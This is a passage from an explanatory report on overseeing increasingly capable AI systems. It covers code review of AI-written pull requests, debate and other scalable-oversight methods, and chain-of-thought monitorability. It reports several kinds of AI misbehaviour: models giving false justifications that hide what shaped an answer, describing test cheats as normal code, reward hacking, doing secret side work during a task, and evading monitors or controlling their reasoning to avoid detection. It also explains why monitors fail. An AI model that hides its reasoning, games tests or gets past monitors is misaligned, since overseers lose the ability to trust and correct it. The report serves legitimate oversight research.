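| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level, but AI caused only part of this rise. He et al. compared developers with coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate was that AI multiplied output per developer by 1.46. The company's total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

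For every 100 pull requests at the start, about 39 received a written comment from a human reviewer and 11 had no human review. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 at the start, of which about 65 received comments and 99 had no human review. People were doing more detailed reviewing in total, but the number of pull requests with no human review had grown ninefold.

### What flat merge and revert rates show

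The company's merge rate, the share of pull requests that enter the codebase, stayed roughly flat. This is weak evidence about the quality of review, because reviewers decide which changes merge. If they approved everything without reading it, the rate would be 100%.

The revert rate is more informative. Developers revert a change when they undo it after merging, so careless review should lead to more reverts. At this company, reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair.

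A revert only happens if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo it. The revert rate therefore doesn't reflect security holes that nobody has exploited, or code that works today but will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than pull requests overall, 2.6 times compared with 1.8 times, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

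These gaps matter more for a self-improving system, because a change may cause harm that appears only in later versions, long after anyone would think to revert it.

### Do people approve machine output without scrutiny?

The typical reviewer at the company commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. An approval without a comment may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but some of the extra code likely needed comments. Reviewers probably had limited attention for detailed work and approved most of the rest more quickly.

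AI developers' own repositories show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but the difference disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. This suggests a small number of prolific contributors account for much of the difference.

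Review was rarest for heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls "fleet operators". Their review rate fell below 30%, or to about 40% in a fixed set of active repositories. The rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so automation doesn't explain the whole gap between them and other contributors.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests by people working with AI in open-source projects close without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. One would expect their changes to get slower and closer review, since they know the code less well.

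Other evidence suggests that reviewers are more likely to be overloaded than to trust AI blindly. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those from people, although they merged faster. He and colleagues found that AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than comparable changes and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. Most reviewers surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported more pull requests and described low-effort AI submissions from newcomers as a burden.

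More reviewers would help, but only if companies used them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes a company's capacity for oversight from the oversight it achieves, because a company that is able to run a check may skip it to save time or money.

### Helping a weaker judge

Extra time doesn't help someone who can't tell whether the work is right. Scalable oversight means methods that let a weaker judge supervise a more capable system. They are meant to break one hard judgement into smaller ones that a person can make.

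The simplest method uses a critique model. One AI model does the work, another lists possible faults, and a person checks each one. A reviewer may struggle to find a bug in 2,000 lines of code, but can quickly test a claim that one function fails when its input is empty. The reviewer still depends on the critic to find the important faults, and an empty list may mean only that the critic missed them.

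Recursive decomposition breaks the work into parts. To check an AI system's summary of a long book, for example:

1. The system summarises each chapter.
2. People compare each chapter summary with its chapter.
3. The system combines the chapter summaries into a summary of the book.
4. People compare that with the chapter summaries.

No one has to read the whole book, but if the process needs 20 separate checks and each is right 98% of the time, all 20 are right only about 67% of the time. Some faults appear only when the parts are combined. Two pieces of code can each be correct but fail together because one uses metres and the other uses feet.

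In a variant called recursive reward modelling, AI models do some of the checking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes models that have learned to predict people's preferences giving feedback to other models, which can then help train more capable ones. This saves people time, but if an early model predicts people's preferences wrongly, the mistake may carry over to the models it helps train.

A further method trains a strong model to write solutions that a weaker one can check:

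1. A small model learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, on problems with known answers.
2. The strong model practises writing correct solutions that the small model accepts.
3. In a separate role, the strong model practises writing wrong solutions that the small model accepts.
4. The small model learns from the wrong solutions that fooled it, and the cycle repeats.

Researchers hope that people will also find the resulting solutions easier to check. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) groups this method with debate, because both use competition to bring out information that a weaker judge may miss. But the training needs problems with known answers and also produces a model that is good at writing convincing mistakes.

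### How debate is supposed to work

In debate, one AI system proposes an answer and another argues against it. They reply to each other until they reach a point that a person can judge. In training, the winner gets the reward.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a debate over a large pull request. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value, and the pull request's author traces through the function to defend it. The critic then disputes what a library does at one step, the author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge only has to look up which version is installed and doesn't need to understand the whole pull request.

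Complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems need, provides an argument that this could work for very hard questions. Suppose an AI system claims to know the result of a computation with about a million steps, and the judge can check only one step. The debate goes like this:

1. The first debater states what was in the computer's memory halfway through.
2. The second debater says which half contains a mistake.
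3. The first debater states what was in memory halfway through that half, and they continue in the same way.
4. After about 20 halvings, one step remains, and the judge checks it.

If the claimed result is wrong, at least one half must contain a mistake, so a good critic can always choose a faulty half. If the result is right and the first debater is honest, both halves are correct and the critic can't win. Each extra round doubles the length of computation the judge can settle, so a debate of 100 rounds could cover more steps than any real computer could run.

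A judge who works alone in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) can solve the problems in the class P. If one AI system supplies a proof, the judge can settle problems in NP, whose correct "yes" answers have short proofs. With two perfect debaters, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers widely believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

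The judge may not need to read most of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many bits of the transcript a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict, and proves that very few can be enough, even for complex tasks.

This argument assumes that the critic can always tell which part contains the mistake. A critic with unlimited computing power can, but real AI systems have limits that a dishonest debater can exploit.

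### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Factoring shows how people can check work they could not have done themselves. Suppose a debater claims that 8,051 has no factors other than 1 and itself. The debater splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A critic soon finds that 83 is a factor and challenges the range that contains it.

Suppose 8,051 is replaced with a well-chosen 600-digit number. Both debaters can run a fast test to learn that the number has other factors, so both know that one of the ten claims must be false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, which are too hard to find. As the ranges get narrower, the critic eventually has to guess. If the critic guesses wrong, the judge sees a range with no factor in it, and the false claim wins.

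An obfuscated argument has a flaw that neither side in a debate can easily find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that such arguments arose naturally in earlier debate experiments. A self-improving system could make one by splitting the claim that its successor is safe into hundreds of plausible smaller claims, one of which is false.

One solution is to require the first debater to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version called doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge has to settle only a small share of the steps and neither debater needs unlimited computing power. But writing out every step can take enormous effort. In the pull request example, the author would have to document how and why every piece of code works.

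### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different solution, in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. They call the first debater Alice and the second Bob.

1. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. Alice chooses one and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits that claim further.
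4. She gains if Bob's later probabilities show that she was right about the direction of his error, and loses if they show the opposite. A person judges the last claim.

Suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her average gain is

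0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice gains nothing by hiding the flaw, because Bob knows that exactly one of the ten must fail and can still say with certainty that her overall claim is false.

The method also makes it harder for honest debaters to win, because Bob can express doubts about many parts of a correct argument too. Alice needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion still holds when its parts are slightly uncertain. If each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion may have at most a ρε chance of changing. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

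Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears if 2 of those 8 are wrong. If the 2 wrong studies are chosen at random, each of the 8 has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, but the majority disappears every time, so ρ is 4. An argument whose conclusion depends on all ten of its claims is less stable. If one claim chosen at random is false, each has a 1/10 chance of being false, but the conclusion fails every time, so ρ is 10.

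Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees for a debate with d levels below the first claim:

- Completeness: with a stable argument whose parts she can answer, an honest Alice can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1).
- Soundness: whatever strategy Alice uses, some strategy for Bob keeps her average earnings to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more.

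The soundness guarantee holds even if Alice's argument is unstable. When no stable argument exists, the method can reject a correct answer, but it doesn't reward Alice for a wrong one.

These rewards can be very small. With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/256, or about 0.004. The margin η must be smaller than this to separate honest from dishonest play, and the proof's bound on Bob's computing grows with 1/η². The bound also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each split. For ten claims, that factor alone is about a billion. Real systems might need less computing, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove only that the problem has a solution under their assumptions, and they haven't tested the method on AI systems.

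Their first version of the theorem also contained an error in its definition of stability. Three of them found it and published a correction. So even the guarantees for an oversight method need checking.

### What happens as the gap in ability grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the supervised system becomes more capable. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent. They compared the models' general ability using Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 10 games out of 11.

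Ability in a particular game may grow faster or slower than general ability, so the researchers fitted a separate line for each role in each game. They used these lines to calculate how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points above the first overseer.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out in a group discussion which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
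| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault that the opponent hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest score, at 51.7%, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, so the judge has lost nearly all ability to tell who is right. The other games have lower scores, but random play almost never succeeds in them.

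The figures already include help from intermediate overseers. A trusted model can check a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. This makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If three steps each succeed 80% of the time, all three succeed only 51% of the time. The calculation uses the number of steps that gives the best overall chance of success.

In all four games, overseers succeed less often as the gap grows, but the exact percentages are less reliable. In the code games that the models actually played, even the strongest attackers didn't clearly win more than half the time against the weakest overseers, so the 10% figure depends on the fitted lines. Stronger models were more likely to produce a working fault but no better at hiding one. All the players were AI models, whereas a company's engineers may know their codebase well and have days to investigate.

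### Experiments with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested oversight methods on 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology, such as safety concerns about mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). One defended a true statement and the other a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants began with a mistaken belief about the topic.

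A separate group of participants questioned a single AI adviser, who argued for one of the two statements. Researchers call this consultancy.

| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate improved people's judgement from a low starting point, but individual judges still ended up less than eight points above chance. They started about ten points below the consultancy group, so part of their gain may be recovery from an unlucky start. The percentages imply that each of these two groups had fewer than 100 people, and the nine-point difference between their final scores could be random variation.

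Combining independent votes looks more promising than discussion. When people discussed a debate in groups, their accuracy barely changed, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. Confidence also helped identify correct judgements. Those made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they were only 28% of the total. A company could accept confident judgements and investigate the rest, but at that rate it would have to investigate 72% of them.

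Carro and colleagues also tried weaker AI models as judges, and some became more accurate while others became less so. In the earlier experiments they summarise, debate worked best when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Without that advantage, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer the question directly.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) argues that consultancy is closer than debate to how people use AI systems today, since a user usually has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. For example, an engineer who reads Claude's explanation of its own code hears no opposing argument unless someone arranges for one. The paper also drops the common assumption in debate theory that the judge always carries out a check correctly. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carrying it out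 makes a mistake.

The way a debater argues can also sway people's judgment. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as a logical fallacy, unnecessary jargon, extra length, or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's view. Sometimes that side was accusing the real culprit, and sometimes an innocent suspect. The tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

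The researchers kept only tricks that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so an average trick may have less effect. They also manipulated only one side at a time, and the effects might partly cancel if both sides used tricks. But training a system to win debates would reward it for finding the tricks that work.

Experiments that train models through debate have had mixed results. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model solves a problem, another criticises the solution, the first replies and an AI judge decides. Carro and colleagues call their results the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. They also cite another experiment in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), it is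 too early to rank oversight methods for agents that do real work.

### Judging open-ended research

The detective stories and science debates had correct answers. In open-ended research, someone has to judge whether the data were suitable, whether the conclusion follows and whether the result was worth finding. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They then asked the original authors, who were unusually well qualified to judge, to grade the results.

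One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. They handled the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers. One paper scored 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

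Expert judgement worked here because the authors had spent months on the same questions and knew what data and comparisons a convincing answer needed. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on tabular data, saw that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and then concluded that no such signal could work. He called this "a huge leap". The questions were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have copied the authors' answers.

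Ordinary peer review is much less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review.

The better judgement relied on months of earlier research and took days of review, so the study covered only two papers. At three days each, one expert would need about nine working years to review OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts. The graders knew that an AI agent had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The papers' faults were serious enough that bias probably didn't decide the outcome. However, newer models might do better.

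The agents' own AI review system, a cheaper alternative to the experts, found many of the faults that the experts later found, and never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision. But it listed serious faults alongside minor ones and usually gave a "weak reject", while the experts clearly rejected the papers. The agents responded to the AI reviews by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. Since both papers were poor, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers could tell good papers from bad or would have rejected any paper.

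The authors could judge these papers so well because they had already done the research. The study therefore doesn't show that people can check research beyond their own ability. An expert checking such research might still notice badly chosen data or a conclusion that doesn't follow, but would have no answer of their own to compare with the agent's.

Kirgis and colleagues also learned a lot from the agents' logs. For example, one agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Readers could not have known from the finished paper alone how little it had explored.

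## Can people still follow the system's reasoning?

An agent's log shows what it did, such as stopping its exploration after five hours. The log includes the agent's reasons only if the agent wrote them down. Most leading models write a chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Developers run a monitor, usually another AI model, that reads this text and flags anything suspicious. A reviewer who can't tell whether an unusual piece of code is sound can still understand a sentence in which the agent plans to fool a test.

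### Legible, faithful and monitorable

A chain of thought is legible if a person can read and follow it. It is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect the behaviour that matters. Suppose an agent has to speed up some training code and does so by removing a correctness check. It might write any of these:

- "Remove the check, since nobody will look." This is legible, faithful and monitorable.
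- "Reorganise the loop to avoid repeated work." This is legible, but it is false and would mislead a monitor.
- "chk 0, t dn, ok." This may be faithful, but few people could read it.
- A page about six other ideas that had no influence on the result, followed by "remove the check". Most of this isn't faithful, but the monitor gets what it needs.

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes work showing that models can appear faithful yet be hard to monitor because they leave out key factors.

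Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes an easy measurement in which a language model grades the text for legibility and coverage. Coverage means the text includes the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Leading models scored high on both in 2025. But an invented explanation can also be clear and complete, so high scores don't show that the text is true.

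### Why an incomplete account can still help

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model needs its written reasoning as working memory on hard tasks. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several other organisations wrote the position paper.

Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. During one pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from the last layers can return to the first ones only if the model writes it as a token (a word or part of a word) and reads that token on the next pass. If a model has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation, a calculation with 1,000 consecutive steps takes at least ten passes, so the model must write out intermediate results at least nine times.

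Models learn to write from human language, so by default they use words in roughly the usual way, although their written reasoning could in principle be a private code.

OpenAI tested the argument with maths problems that its GPT-6 Astra model needs 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model secretly worked on these problems during an unrelated coding job. A monitor with access to both the model's text and its actions detected the extra maths every time.

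Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud, and distinguish it from a propensity to do so. Models often write down plans when they don't need to, including phrases like "Let's hack". This habit has helped researchers catch misbehaviour, but training can remove it. Necessity is a firmer basis for monitoring, though it guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears. The incriminating part may be short enough to leave out, and some harmful actions may need little reasoning.

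### Do models mention what changed their answers?

Researchers usually test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Anthropic ran such a test in April 2025. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers instead of mentioning the hints. A self-improving system that learned to exploit a faulty test might do the same.

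The results depend heavily on the hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports a higher rate for the same model. *Lie to Me* cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which the rate ranged from near zero to nearly 100%.

| Test of DeepSeek R1 | Cases in which it mentioned the hint |
|---|---|
| Logic puzzles with a harmful hint | 94.6% |
| General-knowledge questions, Chua and Evans | 59% |
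| Test questions, Anthropic | 39% |
| Logic puzzles with a helpful hint | under 2% |

Chua and Evans also tested a DeepSeek model without special training in reasoning, which described the hint's influence only 7% of the time. The explanations reasoning models give are therefore more informative than those of earlier models, though they still leave out a lot.

Counting how often models mention a hint may exaggerate how unfaithful their written reasoning is. Exame describes a reply by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test passed other tests of faithfulness. Korbak and colleagues also object that such tests don't distinguish reasoning a model has to write down from reasoning it only tends to write down. Following a hint takes almost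 no reasoning, so a model that leaves the hint out might still have to write down a long plan.

Reasoning can also be unfaithful when a question contains no planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions and looked for contradictions. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, with a different argument each time. Reasoning models did this too, though less often.

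An older method is to edit a model's chain of thought and check whether its answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes. If an inserted mistake has no effect, the model probably didn't rely on the text for its answer. Larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most of the tasks. This fits the working-memory argument, since a more capable model can do more of a given task without the text.

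### Testing a monitor directly

For oversight, it matters more whether a monitor catches the behaviour than whether the text is faithful in every detail. OpenAI measures this with a set of tests that it published in 2025. One model does a task, a second acts as monitor and answers a question about what the first did, and the researchers compare its answer with the truth. There are three kinds of test:

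- Intervention: the researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor judges whether it influenced the answer.
- Process: the task has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor identifies the steps the model took.
- Outcome: the monitor predicts a property of the result, such as whether the code cheats on its tests.

The score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = (share of real cases flagged) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

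A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no innocent cases, and a coin toss scores 0.25.

Intervention tests need an extra precaution, because a hint changes only some answers and the researchers must estimate how many. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies OpenAI's tests to another model, describes sampling 30 responses with the intervention and 30 without. One set of responses is used to choose which questions to keep, and a separate set is used to calculate the score. This removes the bias that comes from using the same responses for both. Suppose a hint really changes 3 answers in 30 but by luck seems to change 6. The question would look worth keeping, but if the score came from those same responses, a monitor that caught all 3 real cases would appear to have missed half.

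### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol for most text lengths, as did one that also saw the model's actions. A monitor that saw only the actions did better on Astra, but some of that gain came from flaws in the tests.

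Most of the decline occurs because Astra writes less, and more often writes nothing or almost nothing. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, the gap was much smaller among long ones, but it remained on two sets of tasks. On those tasks, the intervention changed Astra's answers, but the text gave a reason that seemed unrelated to the intervention. On coding tasks that were impossible to do honestly, Astra also tended to describe a cheat as normal code organisation, while Sol more openly called it a way round the rules.

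The card includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI measured how hard a maths problem each model could solve without writing any reasoning. It rated difficulty by how long a problem takes a person, and reported the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Both OpenAI and AISI also tested controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its own chain of thought, such as avoiding a certain word. High controllability is a bad sign because a model that can shape its chain of thought can make it misleading.

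| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Maths without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Controllability, texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controllability (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

AISI warns that some of the maths problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result. AISI also didn't have time to test how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent.

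In one controllability test, Astra had to answer a history question while thinking about something else. It wrote about a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug in its chain of thought, then gave the right answer. The question was easy enough to answer without written reasoning. When told to avoid detection, Astra sometimes got past monitors, mainly on tasks that needed little written reasoning. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's November successor is better at evading monitors in some tests.

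OpenAI released Astra anyway because its other tests suggested that the model misbehaves less. The last row of the table is part of that evidence, but its flags also came from a monitor. If monitors detect less of what Astra does, some of the fall from 73 to 34 may be misbehaviour they missed. Obvious damage, such as deleted files, would probably still show up in the actions, so at least some of the improvement is likely real.

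These results overturned a reassuring finding from six months earlier, in March, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were very bad at such control. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives rates from 0.1% to 36.1% across more than 13 models, with most below 10%. The March study also found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, made control more than ten times rarer, whereas in Astra control increased during that training.

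### Hiding the reasoning from graders

Training that rewards how the reasoning looks can make a chain of thought less informative. Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing a set of tests and loses 1 point if the grader reads in its reasoning that it cheated. An honest attempt passes only 30% of the time, while cheating always passes.

| What the model does | Average reward if the grader reads the reasoning | Average reward if it doesn't |
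|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes that it is cheating | 0 | 1 |
| Cheats and leaves this out | 1 | 1 |

Developers hide the chain of thought from automated graders so that training doesn't teach the model to conceal cheating. When a grader reads the reasoning, the model earns the most reward by cheating without mentioning it. Hiding the reasoning doesn't make the model act more honestly, because cheating still earns reward, but the model gains nothing extra by leaving it out of the reasoning. A monitor separate from training can then find the cheating, and people can repair the tests.

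Korbak and colleagues point out that training can affect a model's reasoning even when developers don't train on the reasoning directly. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good can also change the reasoning. If people who rate answers can see the chain of thought, it may influence their ratings, which developers then use to train graders. Repairing the tests also has an effect over many training runs, because developers fix the cheats that models mention and leave the others in place. Chua and Evans found some evidence of this kind of pressure. Training with reward models, which score answers by how much people would like them, seemed to make responses less faithful.

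OpenAI says it is fairly confident that no significant grading of this kind acted directly on Astra's chain of thought, but Astra's monitorability still fell. Hiding the chain of thought from graders remains sensible, but the drop must have had other causes.

### Compressed language and data from other models

Training that rewards only correct answers does not reward a model for writing good English. If clipped notes work as well as full sentences, the model's writing may drift towards them. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models trained this way moved away from readable text.

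Astra shows some of this drift. AISI found that its style was more compressed than that of earlier OpenAI models, with more unclear phrases, though people could still generally understand the text. Early evidence suggested that it might become harder to read in the later steps of a long task, when people overseeing an agent would need to understand it.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that monitorability can improve on its own when models train on problems with checkable answers. This paper and the contrast between the March results and Astra suggest that the outcome depends on training details that nobody outside the companies can examine.

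Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this can increase controllability, possibly because a new model picks up its predecessor's habits, including its control over how it writes. The study measured controllability and the ability to work without written reasoning, which OpenAI calls imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. OpenAI still expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

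### Reasoning in activations

A model can also reason in its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs. Every model does this to some extent, and better models do more of it. OpenAI's study found that a model's ability to work without written reasoning improves as the model gets better at predicting text, even before any training in reasoning. Some changes to the architecture also improve this ability.

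Recurrent depth is one change that can make a system's reasoning harder to follow. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that sends its activations through the same block of layers repeatedly before it writes the next token. A 20-layer block used five times gives as many consecutive steps as 100 layers, without the extra weights. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses this method, and that safety researchers were worried because part of the reasoning no longer appears in words.

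Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes his statement and two objections to it:

- Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety group Redwood Research, pointed out that OpenAI might be able to raise the number of repetitions later with little effort, as if turning up a dial.
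- Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers behind prover-estimator debate, argued that limiting depth provides little safety unless the limit is very low. A network with hundreds of layers can already do a lot between one token and the next.

The essay also gives a rough estimate that supports Irving. In experiments with open models, 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of task a model could do without written reasoning. At that rate, doubling the layers would make the length about six times as great, so a factor of two is not obviously small. The essay presents the figure without much confidence, and predicts that repeated layers would help less than new ones.

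Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, thinks the architecture matters less than the headlines suggested. Repeating layers doesn't suppress the written reasoning, and making a model larger would also let it do more between tokens. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture doesn't explain Astra's higher controllability. But depth is easier to increase when it requires no new weights, so Greenblatt's worry about future models still applies. Redwood Research wants developers to disclose their models' opaque serial depth, roughly the longest chain of steps a model can take without passing through readable text. Outsiders could then track how that depth changes without learning the whole design.

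### Very long chains of thought

Long chains of thought are easier to monitor than short ones in OpenAI's tests, and they are harder for models to control. But people can't read them all. If an agent writes a million tokens a day, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one day's text. In practice, a model has to read the text or summarise it for a person.

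Both solutions have had problems. AISI found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks by Astra. Exame reports that in a later security simulation, AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to review records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it was given only the actions, and 51% when it was also given the full chain of thought.

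OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain the result. The result conflicts with OpenAI's tests, where monitors that could read the reasoning usually did much better than those that saw only the actions. One explanation is that a monitor can dismiss a correct suspicion after reading a plausible justification, especially when it comes from the same family as the model it is checking and tends to miss the same problems. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models. AISI said this made its evaluations less effective, and it also makes the check less independent.

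It may be safer to have one monitor judge the actions before a second one reads the explanation. If either raises an alarm, a person investigates. This would catch more violations than a single monitor whose judgment the explanation can influence, but it would also produce more false alarms.

### Can looking inside the model replace reading its text?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its activations. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presented a method called the Jacobian lens, which lists words that a model is in a position to say but may never write. The method works like this:

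1. Take the activations h at some layer, and the activations h_final at the last layer, from which the model picks its next token.
2. Measure how a small change in h would change h_final, both at the current token and at later ones.
3. Average these effects over 1,000 ordinary texts. This gives a table of numbers, J.
4. For a new text, multiply J by the activations at that layer, and use the model's own output step to turn the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

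In symbols, with W for the output step:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns them into positive scores that add up to 1. The averaging in the third step picks out activations that generally make the model more likely to say a word, and leaves out effects specific to one text.

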